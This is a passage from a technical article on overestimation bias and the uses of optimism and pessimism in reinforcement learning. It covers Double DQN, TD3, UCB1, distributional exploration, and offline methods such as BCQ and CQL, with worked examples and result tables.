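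Double DQN scored higher in 30 games and lower in 18, and neither method scored in Montezuma's Revenge. The comparison slightly favours DQN, because the researchers kept settings chosen for it. In a harder test, where play began from positions reached by a human expert, the median score rose from 47.5% with DQN to 88.4% with Double DQN. It reached 116.7% after some tuning, which included refreshing the older copy of the network only every 30,000 steps. Just after each refresh the two networks are identical, so Double DQN briefly works the same way as DQN.

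### Separating the two estimates further

Double DQN only partly separates choosing an action from evaluating it, because the network that evaluates is an older copy of the one that chooses and shares most of its errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reports that Double DQN still overestimates action values in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception is Montezuma's Revenge, where the learners earned no rewards.

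Their own algorithm, DDQL, is closer to the tabular original. It trains two sets of action values on different batches of stored experience and uses each set to evaluate the actions chosen with the other. The two sets share every layer of the network except the last. DDQL overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and performed better in 47. Its average score over the middle half of all runs was 31% higher.

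Two completely separate networks reduced the estimates further, often to below the true values, but the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%, which suggests that removing bias is not all that matters. An intermediate design, in which the two sets share only the early layers, gained 32% and also underestimated in many games. Giving each of the separate networks its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and made the scores much worse. Nagarajan and his co-authors suggest that networks trained on different data have to generalize better, and that sharing layers makes this easier.

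*Averaged-DQN* still takes the maximum, but it makes the estimates less noisy by averaging several older copies of the network when it calculates a target. If four copies had independent errors, averaging them would halve the standard error, and the overestimate for three worthless actions would fall from 0.85 to 0.42 of the original standard error. Successive copies of one network are too similar to have independent errors, so the real benefit is smaller. According to *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, some upward bias remains however many copies the learner averages.

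### Actors that follow their critic's mistakes

A robot's action is a set of motor commands, each of which can take any value within a range, so the learner can't list the actions and pick the best. *Actor-critic* methods train two networks instead. The critic estimates the value of an action in a given state. The actor chooses the action, and training shifts its choices toward actions with higher estimated values.

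The actor drifts toward actions that the critic overrates, even though this procedure takes no explicit maximum. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved that a small update of this kind leads to an overestimate even if the critic is right, on average, about the policy that a perfect critic would have produced. They checked this on two simulated walking robots by comparing the critic's estimates in 10,000 states with the average actual return over 1,000 episodes. DDPG, a leading algorithm at the time, clearly overestimated the return.

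Double DQN's remedy hardly helped here, because an actor changes so slowly that the current network and its older copy are nearly the same. Two actors with two critics worked better but still overestimated, since both critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates. Fujimoto and his co-authors therefore used one actor, two critics and the lower of the critics' two estimates:

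target = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)),

where a′ is the actor's choice in the next state, plus a little noise. Both critics learn from this same target. The full algorithm is called TD3, and the minimum is known as *clipped double Q-learning*. These are average returns at the end of training, over ten runs of a million steps:

| Simulated robot | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum | Two actors and two critics |
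|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 2,446 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 3,100 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 1,774 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,434 |

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates made a large difference for three of the simulated robots and almost none for HalfCheetah. It can make the estimates too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far preferable to making them too high. The actor avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors don't spread from one target to the next. They can last, however, because the actor rarely tries those actions again, which is the hot stove effect.

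### How the minimum penalizes disagreement

The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them. Half the gap is also the standard deviation of the two numbers. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, give the general form as

pessimistic value = average of the critics − β × standard deviation of the critics,

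where β sets the degree of pessimism. With two critics, β = 1 gives exactly the minimum and β = 0 gives the plain average.

Suppose a learner compares a familiar action, on which its critics roughly agree, with one that it has hardly tried:

| Action | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Average | Half the gap | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Hardly tried | 6 | 16 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

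A learner using only the second critic would prefer the unfamiliar action, by 16 to 11. Averaging the two critics still puts the unfamiliar action ahead, by 11 to 10. Taking the lower of the two estimates for each action puts the familiar action ahead, by 9 to 6.

The same happens on average if both actions are really worth 10. The lower of two independent, normally distributed estimates is too low by 0.56 standard errors on average, so an action whose estimates have a standard error of 1 looks worth 9.4, and one whose estimates have a standard error of 5 looks worth 7.2. Taking the lowest estimate of each action therefore counts against poorly known actions, whereas choosing the highest of several estimates favours them. Fujimoto and his co-authors expected this preference for well-known states to make policy updates safer.

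TD3 penalizes disagreement between its two critics only indirectly. It uses the minimum of their estimates in the targets but trains the actor on the first critic alone, so an action loses value if it leads to a state where the critics disagree.

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates should barely lower the value of an action that has variable returns but that the learner has tried often, so, like shrinkage, it isn't a form of risk aversion. It also doesn't protect against disasters that are missing from the data, because TD3 trains both critics on the same batches of experience. If that experience contains no falls, both critics will probably overrate a dangerous action by a similar amount.

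### Choosing the number of critics

*Maxmin Q-learning*, which Lan, Pan, Fyshe and White introduced in 2020, applies this idea to problems where the agent chooses from a list of actions. It takes the lowest of several estimates for each action, then picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. Taking the minimum lowers the chosen action's estimate, while taking the maximum raises it. For three actions with a true value of zero and independent, normal estimation errors with a standard error of one, the chosen action's estimate averages +0.85 with one estimate per action, +0.13 with two and −0.22 with three.

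The number of critics that brings the bias closest to zero depends on the problem. With only two worthless actions, two critics already give a bias of −0.10. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* classes Maxmin among the methods that always overestimate, whereas Nagarajan and colleagues describe it as a way to control bias in either direction. The calculation supports the second description.

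Randomized ensembled double Q-learning (REDQ) is a related method for robots. It trains a larger group of critics and, for each update, takes the minimum over a few of them chosen at random. As in Maxmin, taking the minimum over more critics lowers the estimates.

### Large critics that do without the minimum

The minimum became standard in robot learning, but several later studies have found that it can do more harm than good. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested 64 combinations of techniques on 14 simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. Every combination was a variant of SAC, another actor-critic algorithm that normally uses the minimum. The researchers estimated the true values from sampled runs and compared them with the critics' estimates.

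*Layer normalization*, which rescales the signals inside each layer of a network to a standard average and spread, reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose, as did spectral normalization, another general technique. Taking the minimum helped in tasks where a simulated body had to move around but considerably lowered performance in tasks where a robot arm had to handle objects. Corrections such as the minimum often lowered performance in learners that already used normalization or periodically reset their networks.

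A second paper with some of the same authors, *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024), introduced BRO, a learner with a critic about seven times the usual size. BRO uses layer normalization and resets, explores with deliberate optimism, and averages its critics' estimates. It set new records across 40 tasks. Going back to the minimum of those estimates instead of their average was among the three most damaging changes the team tried, along with shrinking the critic and training it less often on each piece of data. The advantage of averaging was larger for smaller critics and early in training.

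Averaging was safe only with a suitable network, as their tests on simulated dogs show:

| Critic's design | Average estimated value | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's network, with layer normalization | 58 | 764 |
| Spectral normalization | 154 | 74 |
| Plain network | 120,000 | 167 |

An episode in these tasks can return at most 1,000, so the plain network's estimates were far too high. The network with spectral normalization gave only moderately high estimates but performed even worse, so overestimation can't fully explain the failures. Its predictions also had very large errors, and the researchers doubt that the failures have a single cause.

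Two papers on humanoid robots reached opposite conclusions about the minimum. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues found in *FastTD3* (May 2025) that, without layer normalization, the minimum generally did better than the average, though they advised tuning the choice for each task. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues added layer normalization in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (December 2025) and found that the average did better.

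The difference in networks probably explains most of this, and it fits the results from 2024. But the papers' results for normalization also differ. It brought no significant gain in the first paper and stabilized learning in the second, where the robots had more moving joints. The evidence in each is fairly thin, because the first comparison rests on three runs per setting and the second paper illustrates the effect on one walking task.

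Averaging the critics' estimates instead of taking their minimum also removes the penalty on actions for which the estimates differ. These comparisons mainly use average scores, so they don't establish whether robots trained without the minimum take more risks.

### Starting high and finishing lower

Some overestimation may be useful early in training, when it leads the learner to try actions and discover their true value. Standard actor-critic methods estimate the value of the actor's current behavior, so the estimates improve only after the actor does, which can slow learning. In *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) start with targets close to the maximum value over the actor's possible actions and slowly move to the average value.

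They do this by weighting the critic's errors unequally. The squared error gets a weight of τ if the target is above the critic's estimate and 1 − τ if it is below. With τ = 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the critic learns values near the top of the range. The researchers steadily lower τ to 0.5, where both kinds of error count equally.

On ten movement tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, changing τ gradually raised SAC's average from 658 to 746 and TD3's from 493 to 740. With τ fixed at 0.9, SAC averaged 588, and at 0.95 it averaged 365. With the gradual change, the bias at the end was about the same as for ordinary SAC. The new versions kept the rest of SAC and TD3, including the minimum, so they combine early optimism with a pessimistic correction. These results don't show whether the same schedule would help a large normalized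 critic that averages.

### More actions and more agents

Correction still matters when there are many actions to choose from. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, from August 2026, compares problems with 20 to 80 actions that are all worth zero on average. Q-learning's overestimates grew with the number of actions, and so did double Q-learning's underestimates. Picking a worse action can't explain the underestimates, because all the actions had the same average value. The hot stove effect may be a cause.

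The paper's remedy uses one set of values to shortlist the K actions with the highest values, then takes the other set's highest value among those actions. This is double Q-learning when K = 1 and overestimates like ordinary Q-learning when the shortlist includes every action, so K can be set between these extremes. In an Asterix environment, the method's average return was at least 53% higher than any competing method's.

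The number of choices grows fastest when several agents act together. Five agents with ten actions each have 10⁵, or 100,000, joint actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, proved that if N agents have k actions each, and the estimates for all joint actions have independent, normal errors with a standard deviation of σ, then

overestimate ≤ σ√(2N ln k).

Quadrupling the number of agents doubles this upper bound. The actual bias can be much smaller if some joint actions are clearly better than others.

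The assumption of independent errors is also unrealistic, because most such learners build the joint value from a separate value for each agent. In the simplest version, the joint value is the sum of the agents' values. If each agent has ten equally good actions, its highest estimate is too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, so the joint estimate for eight agents is too high by about 12.3 (8 × 1.54) of those standard errors. The overestimate then grows in proportion to the number of agents. The bound still holds, because σ, the error in the joint value, also grows.

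QSIM, a method from Li, Zhang and their co-authors, replaces the maximum with a weighted average. The average covers the joint action with the highest estimate and all the alternatives in which a single agent acts differently. For five agents with ten actions each, that means evaluating only 50 candidates, including a few duplicates. Joint actions with effects similar to those of the one with the highest estimate get more weight. A weighted average can't exceed the highest value in it, so the target is never above the usual one. Adding QSIM to several existing methods improved their performance and reduced overestimation in tests that included simulated StarCraft battles.

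## Exploration that rewards uncertainty

Most remedies for overestimation lower a learner's estimates, but designers sometimes raise the estimates for options the learner has rarely tried. The learner then keeps returning to those options, and the results correct its estimates. This optimism counters the risk aversion that arises when a learner abandons an option after unlucky results. The added value must disappear as data accumulate, or the learner will keep favoring risky options.

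### The upper confidence bound

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, apply this idea to a bandit whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Their rule, UCB1, tries each option once and from then on picks the option with the highest value of

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of trials so far and n is the number that went to this option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The sum is an *upper confidence bound*, a number that the option's true value is very unlikely to exceed.

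The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n trials is too low by c or more is at most e^(−2nc²). Auer and colleagues accept a chance of 1/t⁴, which is one in a trillion at step 1,000. Setting e^(−2nc²) equal to 1/t⁴ and taking logarithms gives 2nc² = 4 ln t, so c = √(2 ln t / n). At step 1,000, the bonus is as follows:

| Trials of the option | Bonus |
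|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.17 |

Every average is between 0 and 1, so at this point the learner chooses any option with ten trials over any option with 500. The bonus also grows slowly while an option goes untried, reaching 1.66 by step one million for an option with ten trials, so the learner eventually tries every option again.

### Why high estimates correct themselves

Suppose a learner has tried one option 990 times and found it is worth about 0.6. A second option is worth 0.7, but its first ten trials averaged only 0.4. A learner that compares only averages will stay with the first option and lose 0.1 per choice. Under UCB1, the second option scores 0.4 + 1.18 = 1.58 and the first scores 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72, so the learner tries the second one again. Even if its average stayed at 0.4, it would get about 130 more trials before the first option overtook it.

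If those ten trials had averaged 0.9 instead, both learners would have chosen the second option again and its average would have fallen, so the bonus is needed only to correct estimates that are too low.

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) extends this argument beyond bandits. The learner has a finite list of possible worlds, one of them real. In the simplest version, nothing in these worlds is random. The learner assumes that it is in the world where it could earn the most, acts accordingly, and crosses that world off the list when an observation contradicts it. Because the list is finite, this can happen only a limited number of times. If no observation ever contradicts the assumption, the learner is already earning as much as it could in the best remaining world, so it can't be missing anything better. A learner that assumes the worst can keep missing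 something better, because it may never make the observation that would prove it wrong.

### What the rule guarantees

Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's total regret, the payoff it loses by sometimes choosing a worse option, grows on average no faster than the logarithm of the number of trials. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that, under mild conditions, no method's regret can grow more slowly.

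UCB1 picks a worse option only if the best option's average is unusually low, the worse option's average is unusually high, or the worse option's bonus is still more than half the gap between their true values. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the first two events are rare, and the third can't happen once the worse option has been tried 8 ln t / gap² times. If two options are worth 0.9 and 0.6, UCB1 tries the worse one on average at most about 1,030 times in the first 100,000 trials and at most about 1,230 times in the first million. An ε-greedy learner with ε fixed at 0.1 would try it on average at least 50,000 times in a million.

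In experiments by Auer and colleagues, an ε-greedy learner whose ε fell in proportion to 1/t usually did best when well tuned, but its performance dropped quickly when it wasn't. They also tested a version of UCB1 that gives steadier options a smaller bonus. The bonus is √(V × ln t / n), where V is an upper estimate of the payoffs' variance, capped at 1/4. For an option that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, the bonus at step 1,000 is 0.42 after 10 trials and 0.06 after 500. A variable option therefore gets more trials at first, but its bonus shrinks toward zero because the rule divides the variance by the number of trials. This version did much better than UCB1 in nearly every test, though they could not prove a guarantee for it.

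### Mistaking spread for uncertainty

Counting trials is of little use in an Atari game, where the learner may never see exactly the same screen twice. Some designers have instead based the bonus on the spread of the returns, which *distributional* learners already estimate because they predict the whole distribution of returns for each action. Cho, Han and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pitfall of Optimism* that such a bonus makes the learner seek risk, because the spread includes randomness in the environment that more data cannot remove.

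They tested this on a row of five positions, with the learner starting in the middle. The left end pays about 10. The right end pays about 5 or about 13 with equal probability, which averages 9. Going left is better, but the payoffs on the right have a standard deviation of 4, compared with 0.1 on the left. If the learner's averages are correct and we ignore discounting, a bonus of one standard deviation and a bonus of one standard error give these scores:

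| Trials of each end | Left, plus standard deviation | Right, plus standard deviation | Left, plus standard error | Right, plus standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.1 | 13 | 10.05 | 11 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 13 | 10.01 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 10.1 | 13 | 10.00 | 9.04 |

If the bonus is the standard error, the learner prefers the left end after 16 trials of each end, but if the bonus is the standard deviation, it keeps going right indefinitely.

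DLTV, a method from 2019, tries to avoid this by multiplying the spread by a factor that shrinks over time. But the factor depends on the total number of steps, regardless of which actions the learner took. If spread is the standard deviation, any factor above 0.26 makes the right end look better. In this test, the factor was still 1.1 after 20,000 steps. A factor that shrinks faster may end exploration before the learner has enough experience of the left end. Cho and colleagues conclude that shrinking the bonus over time doesn't solve the underlying problem.

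Their remedy, perturbed quantile regression (PQR), represents each action's returns by a list of equally likely values, but weights these values randomly when it compares actions. Going right looks better than going left only if the 13 on the right gets more than 62.5% of the weight. The spread of an action's returns therefore sometimes counts for it and sometimes against it. The weights become more equal over time, and the learner always updates its estimates with the unweighted distribution. Cho and colleagues proved that the average returns it learns converge to the correct values if the weights even out fast enough.

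They varied the payoffs on the right, keeping the average at 9, and counted how often each method chose the best action:

| Payoffs on the right | No spread bonus (ε-greedy) | DLTV | PQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 10 | 12,293 | 9,997 | 14,546 |
| 5 or 13 | 12,108 | 9,251 | 15,142 |
| 1 or 17 | 11,619 | 7,257 | 14,354 |

DLTV did worse than a learner with no spread bonus, and the difference was largest when the payoffs varied most. When its bonus was multiplied by a random number with a mean of zero, DLTV beat the ε-greedy learner in every setting.

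Across 55 Atari games, PQR had a mean score of 1,121% of the human level, compared with 559% for the ε-greedy version of the same learner. The means overstate the improvement, because the scores for Video Pinball and Berzerk account for the whole difference. PQR raised the median only from 118% to 124%. The gain was clearer when the game randomly repeated the learner's previous action a quarter of the time. In that setting, PQR raised the median from 93% to 123%.

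### Exploring with one estimate and learning from another

An optimistic estimate has to be higher than the true value, but not so high that it is useless. In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) found that inaccuracy is a much bigger problem with neural networks than with tables. A learner that bootstraps from optimistic estimates can also spread their errors to other states, as Q-learning does.

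*Optimistic Actor-Critic* (OAC) avoids this by using optimism only to choose which actions to try. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, were responding to methods such as TD3 that use the minimum of two critics. If that minimum has a false peak, the actor concentrates on actions near the peak and stops trying the ones that would reveal the mistake. OAC still trains its actor and critics on a low estimate, but it explores with a high one:

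average of the critics + β × half the gap between them.

In the earlier example, the critics estimated 9 and 11 for the familiar action and 6 and 16 for the rarely tried one. With β = 1, the optimistic estimates are 11 and 16, so the learner explores toward the rarely tried action. The minimum it learns from stays higher for the familiar action until new data bring the critics closer together. The optimistic estimate can affect the critics only through the data the learner collects.

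OAC also limits how far its exploration can move away from the actor's usual behaviour. Ciosek and colleagues give three reasons: the limit keeps learning stable, it makes catastrophic actions less likely, and the high estimate is reliable only near the actions the actor already takes.

OAC averaged 5,033 on a simulated humanoid task, compared with 4,586 for SAC, which it builds on. Exploring with the low estimate instead of the high one reduced the score on this task but made little difference on the others. OAC did no better than SAC on Walker2d, and the HalfCheetah results varied too much to tell whether it did better there.

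### Adjusting optimism during training

The best degree of optimism may depend on the task. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues found that an optimistic learner did better on HalfCheetah and a pessimistic one on Hopper (*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Their method, TOP, measures two kinds of uncertainty separately. Each of its two critics learns a distribution of returns, which captures the randomness of the outcomes. The difference between the critics measures the learner's lack of knowledge, and TOP uses only this difference to raise or lower its estimates.

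Before each episode, a bandit algorithm picks one of two settings. The pessimistic setting subtracts a multiple of the critics' disagreement, which makes the estimates slightly lower than TD3's minimum, and the optimistic one uses the critics' plain average. After the episode, the algorithm adjusts its preferences according to how much the return improved on the previous episode's. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested each part of TOP separately. These are the average rewards over ten runs of a million steps:

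| Simulated robot | TD3 | With return distributions only | With adjustable optimism only | TOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 12,477 | 13,144 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 6,096 | 6,336 |
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,445 | 5,899 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 3,458 | 3,688 |

Adjustable optimism produced most of the gain on HalfCheetah and Ant. TOP became more optimistic over time on Humanoid and more pessimistic on Hopper, while on Ant it grew more pessimistic until about halfway through training and then reversed. The optimistic setting is a plain average of the critics with no added bonus. Moskovitz and colleagues call it optimistic because that average tends to be too high. The results therefore show the benefit of sometimes dropping pessimism but provide little evidence about raising estimates further.

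*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticizes TOP for learning only once per episode. The signal it learns from is also noisy, since it is the difference between two random returns. In the paper's tests, moderate pessimism helped on Walker and Ant, but the bandit algorithm failed to find it, because an immediate improvement in return didn't seem to indicate faster learning overall. The paper's own method estimates the critics' bias after every update and adjusts the pessimism accordingly.

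Newer methods also do without the bandit algorithm. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) uses one degree of optimism for the critics' targets and another for the actor, and adjusts both continuously during training. DEVOTE, from *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), focuses on measuring uncertainty better. It trains neural networks to estimate both values and the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, and it outperformed strong exploration methods on difficult tasks.

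*Stochastic Actor-Critic* removes overestimation by lowering its estimates more when outcomes are more random. In principle, though, such a penalty doesn't vanish with data either, so it could leave the learner with a lasting preference for steady outcomes.

### When one trial can do irreversible harm

UCB1's guarantee assumes that the learner can always choose again after a bad result, and it counts a disaster as just another loss. Suppose one action pays 1 but loses 2,000 once in a thousand times, while the alternative always pays 0.5. To use UCB1, a designer has to rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, which shrinks the gap between the two options from 1.5 to 0.00075. The bound then allows about 295 million trials of the risky action in the first billion, with about 295,000 disasters. This may be acceptable in a simulator, which can be restarted, but the first disaster might destroy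 a real robot.

Sunehag and Hutter's theorem has a similar limitation. It guarantees that the learner will eventually act as well as possible from the situation it has reached by then. If one of the possible worlds has a treasure at the bottom of a cliff, the learner may jump, find no treasure and rule that world out. The theorem still holds, because the learner from then on acts as well as possible from the bottom of the cliff.

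Lei, Li and Lin (2019), in *Biased Estimates of Advantages over Path Ensembles*, recommend optimism where rewards are rare and caution where a single wrong action can be catastrophic. They calculate several estimates of an action's advantage (how much better it did than the policy's average), each looking a different number of steps ahead. Using the highest estimate about half the time raised the success rate in a maze from the game Doom to nearly 100%, while using the lowest helped in tasks such as walking on two legs. They also show that when an action leads by chance to either a good or a bad state, the highest estimate can leave out the bad state, so the learner prefers that action to a better and more predictable one.

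An agent can be cautious and still explore. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz (2022) gave extra weight to episodes that went badly. In simulated tasks that measure unsafe behaviour, moderate pessimism improved exploration, and it could reduce unsafe behaviour while increasing the total reward. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) adjusted the agent's caution at every step according to how unfamiliar the situation was. Their simulated walkers failed up to seven times less often than learners with a fixed attitude to risk.

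## Learning from a fixed set of recorded experience

Offline reinforcement learning is a way to try to learn a good policy from a fixed set of recorded experience, with no new trials. Hospitals, for example, have years of records but can't let a program experiment on patients to find out which treatments work.

A learner that can try the actions it overrates corrects its estimates from the results. An offline learner can't try them, so its overestimates persist throughout training and become apparent only when someone deploys the policy. Deliberate optimism also serves no purpose offline, because the learner can't explore the options it rates highly.

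### Four records against ten thousand

Suppose a learner has records of eleven options, each of which either succeeds or fails when tried. The first option has 10,000 records and succeeded in half of them. The other ten have only four records each and a true success rate of 30%. The first option is the best choice.

Each of the ten has a probability of 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ = 8.4% of showing three or more successes. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.916¹⁰, or 58%. In that case, a learner that chooses by observed average picks an option with a recorded success rate of at least 75% but a true rate of 30%. In another 40% of cases, the best result among the ten is two successes, which ties with the first option.

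If the learner could keep trying an option that succeeded in three of its first four trials, ten more trials would on average add three more successes and lower its observed success rate to 6/14, or 43%. The learner would then return to the first option. An offline learner can't run more trials, so its estimate stays at 75%.

A pessimistic learner compares *lower confidence bounds* instead of averages. For outcomes between 0 and 1, one such bound is

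average − √(ln(k/δ) / 2n),

where k is the number of options, n is the number of records of this option, and δ is the chance we accept that any of the k bounds is above the true value. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, like the bonus in UCB1, except that the learner subtracts it. With eleven options and δ at 5%, the bounds are as follows:

| Records | Successes | Average | Margin | Lower bound |
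|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.82 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The learner now picks the first option, regardless of the four records of the other options. Shrinkage could also reverse the choice, but it requires a prior over the values of such options.

However, the learner also turns down good options that have few records. Even an option that never fails needs eleven records before its bound exceeds 0.48.

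The margin in this formula depends on the number of records, not on how much the outcomes vary, so it lowers the estimates for a gamble and a steady option equally if both have the same number of records. Pessimism may still discourage dangerous actions, because the people or programs that produce the records often avoid such actions and so leave few records of them.

Its protection against rare disasters depends on the designer knowing the range of possible outcomes. If the best and worst possible outcomes differ by more than 1, the designer has to multiply the margin by that difference. For the earlier action, which yields 1 but loses 2,000 once in a thousand times, the margin after 100 records without a disaster is about 245 when the action is considered alone. This puts its lower bound near −244. But a designer who doesn't know that a loss of 2,000 is possible can't calculate that margin.

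### A mail-order company's customers

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, measured the overestimate in real business data. A company that sold women's clothing by catalogue gave them the histories of about 1.72 million customers. On each of 133 mailing dates over six years, the company had chosen which customers to send a catalogue. Mailing a catalogue cost about 65 cents, and the aim was to maximize discounted profit per customer.

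The researchers sorted customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought, how many items they had bought and how much they had paid per item. From the records they estimated how customers moved between states and how much profit each state brought, with and without a mailing. They then calculated the values of policies from these estimates, treating the results from the full data as the truth.

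Small samples gave almost no bias in the estimated value of the company's existing policy. The researchers split the data into 250 parts and estimated the policy's value from each. The estimates averaged $28.65, compared with $28.54 from all the data, and had a standard deviation of $0.97.

The bias appeared when the researchers used a sample to choose a policy. They calculated the best policy from about 1% of the data and then estimated its value twice, once from the same 1% and once from the remaining 99%. The first estimate was higher by about $2.10 on average, or 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59. The best possible policy would have earned only about $5 more than the existing one, so a company that relied on the first estimate could have badly misjudged the benefit of switching. When they chose the policy using 20% of the data, the overestimate fell to 1.6%.

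Mannor and colleagues recommend the usual remedy of estimating the chosen policy's value from separate data. This works only if the errors in the two sets of data are independent. If an analyst fits both sets with the same wrong formula, for example, both fits will share its errors. The policies chosen from 20% of the data also earned about 0.9% less than the optimum, and the researchers had no general solution for this loss.

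### Actions that are missing from the data

The catalogue study assumed that the company had tried both mailing and not mailing in every state, but most of the actions a robot could take never appear in its records. A neural critic gives an estimate for these actions anyway. If a robot's records contain only gentle pushes, and the firmer ones worked better, the critic may extrapolate and give a violent push an even higher estimate.

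The critic learns only from recorded actions, but its targets include the estimated value of the action the current policy would take next. If that action is missing from the data, the data can't correct errors in its estimated value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The policy then shifts toward overrated actions, as it also does in online learning.

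They used three datasets from a simulated hopping robot to test DDPG, the actor-critic algorithm that TD3 improved on. The first came from a learner that had explored widely for a million steps, and the second came from a trained expert. For the third, two learners trained side by side with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one controlled the robot to produce it.

In all three tests, the offline learner did much worse than the policy that had controlled the robot. In the side-by-side test this happened in every trial, even though both learners used the same data and algorithm. Only the learner that controlled the robot could test the actions it mistakenly preferred. The expert's data didn't help, because the offline learner soon switched to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew out of control.

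### Staying close to recorded actions

Their remedy, *batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), limits the actions that the learner may consider. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. A network trained on the records proposes several actions that resemble those recorded in similar states.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal within a narrow range to raise its estimated value.
3. The learner picks the adjusted action with the highest estimated value.

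BCQ imitates the recorded actions when it uses a single proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited. Its targets also use a milder version of TD3's minimum.

BCQ was the only method in the comparison that matched or beat the policy that generated the data in every task. In one test, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this expert, so it had learned to do more than copy the expert's actions.

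For problems without randomness, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a table-based version of their method does at least as well as the policy that produced the data when both start from any recorded state, provided that the data consist of complete runs. In such problems, one record of an action in a given state is enough to show what it does there.

Where outcomes are random, a recorded action can still have a high return by luck. All eleven options in the earlier example appear in the data, so a rule that allows any recorded action would allow the lucky ones too. BCQ's proposals offer more protection because they follow the frequencies in the data. The ten rare options together make up 0.4% of the records, so if the proposals matched these frequencies exactly, a set of ten proposals would include a rare option about 4% of the time.

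### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) lets the learner consider every action but changes how the critic learns. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error:

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions].

The sum is over all actions in state s, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest action value in the state. Minimizing the penalty lowers the critic's highest estimates while keeping its estimates for recorded actions high. A high estimate for an unrecorded action therefore falls, and no data raise it again.

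Kumar and colleagues show that for a basic version of CQL, this amounts to penalizing policies that differ from the one behind the data. For a single decision, each policy π gets the score

estimated return − α × Σ π(a) × [π(a)/b(a) − 1],

where b(a) is the share of the records in which action a appears. Suppose that one of the ten rare options has three successes in four, and α is 0.001. That option makes up one record in 2,510, so always choosing it scores 0.75 − 0.001 × 2,509 = −1.76. Always choosing the first option scores almost exactly 0.50. The penalty is gradual, though, and the policy with the highest score still picks the lucky option about 5% of the time.

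If α is large enough, the critic's average value for the policy's own choices is very likely no higher than the true average. Its estimates for individual actions can still be too high, so CQL is less pessimistic than a method that enforces a lower bound for every action.

The researchers tested CQL on Atari games, using small fractions of the experience that a DQN learner had collected. They compared it with QR-DQN and REM, two methods without such a penalty:

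| Game | Share of the data | CQL | QR-DQN | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 1% | 14,012 | 384 | 343 |
| Qbert | 10% | 13,856 | 7,091 | 8,624 |
| Seaquest | 1% | 779 | 673 | 500 |
| Seaquest | 10% | 3,674 | 2,985 | 3,937 |

In Qbert, CQL scored about 36 times as high as the better of the other two methods with 1% of the data, but less than twice as high with 10%. In Seaquest, REM overtook CQL with the larger dataset. These results fit the theory, in which the penalty needed to prevent overestimates shrinks as the data grow.

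### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

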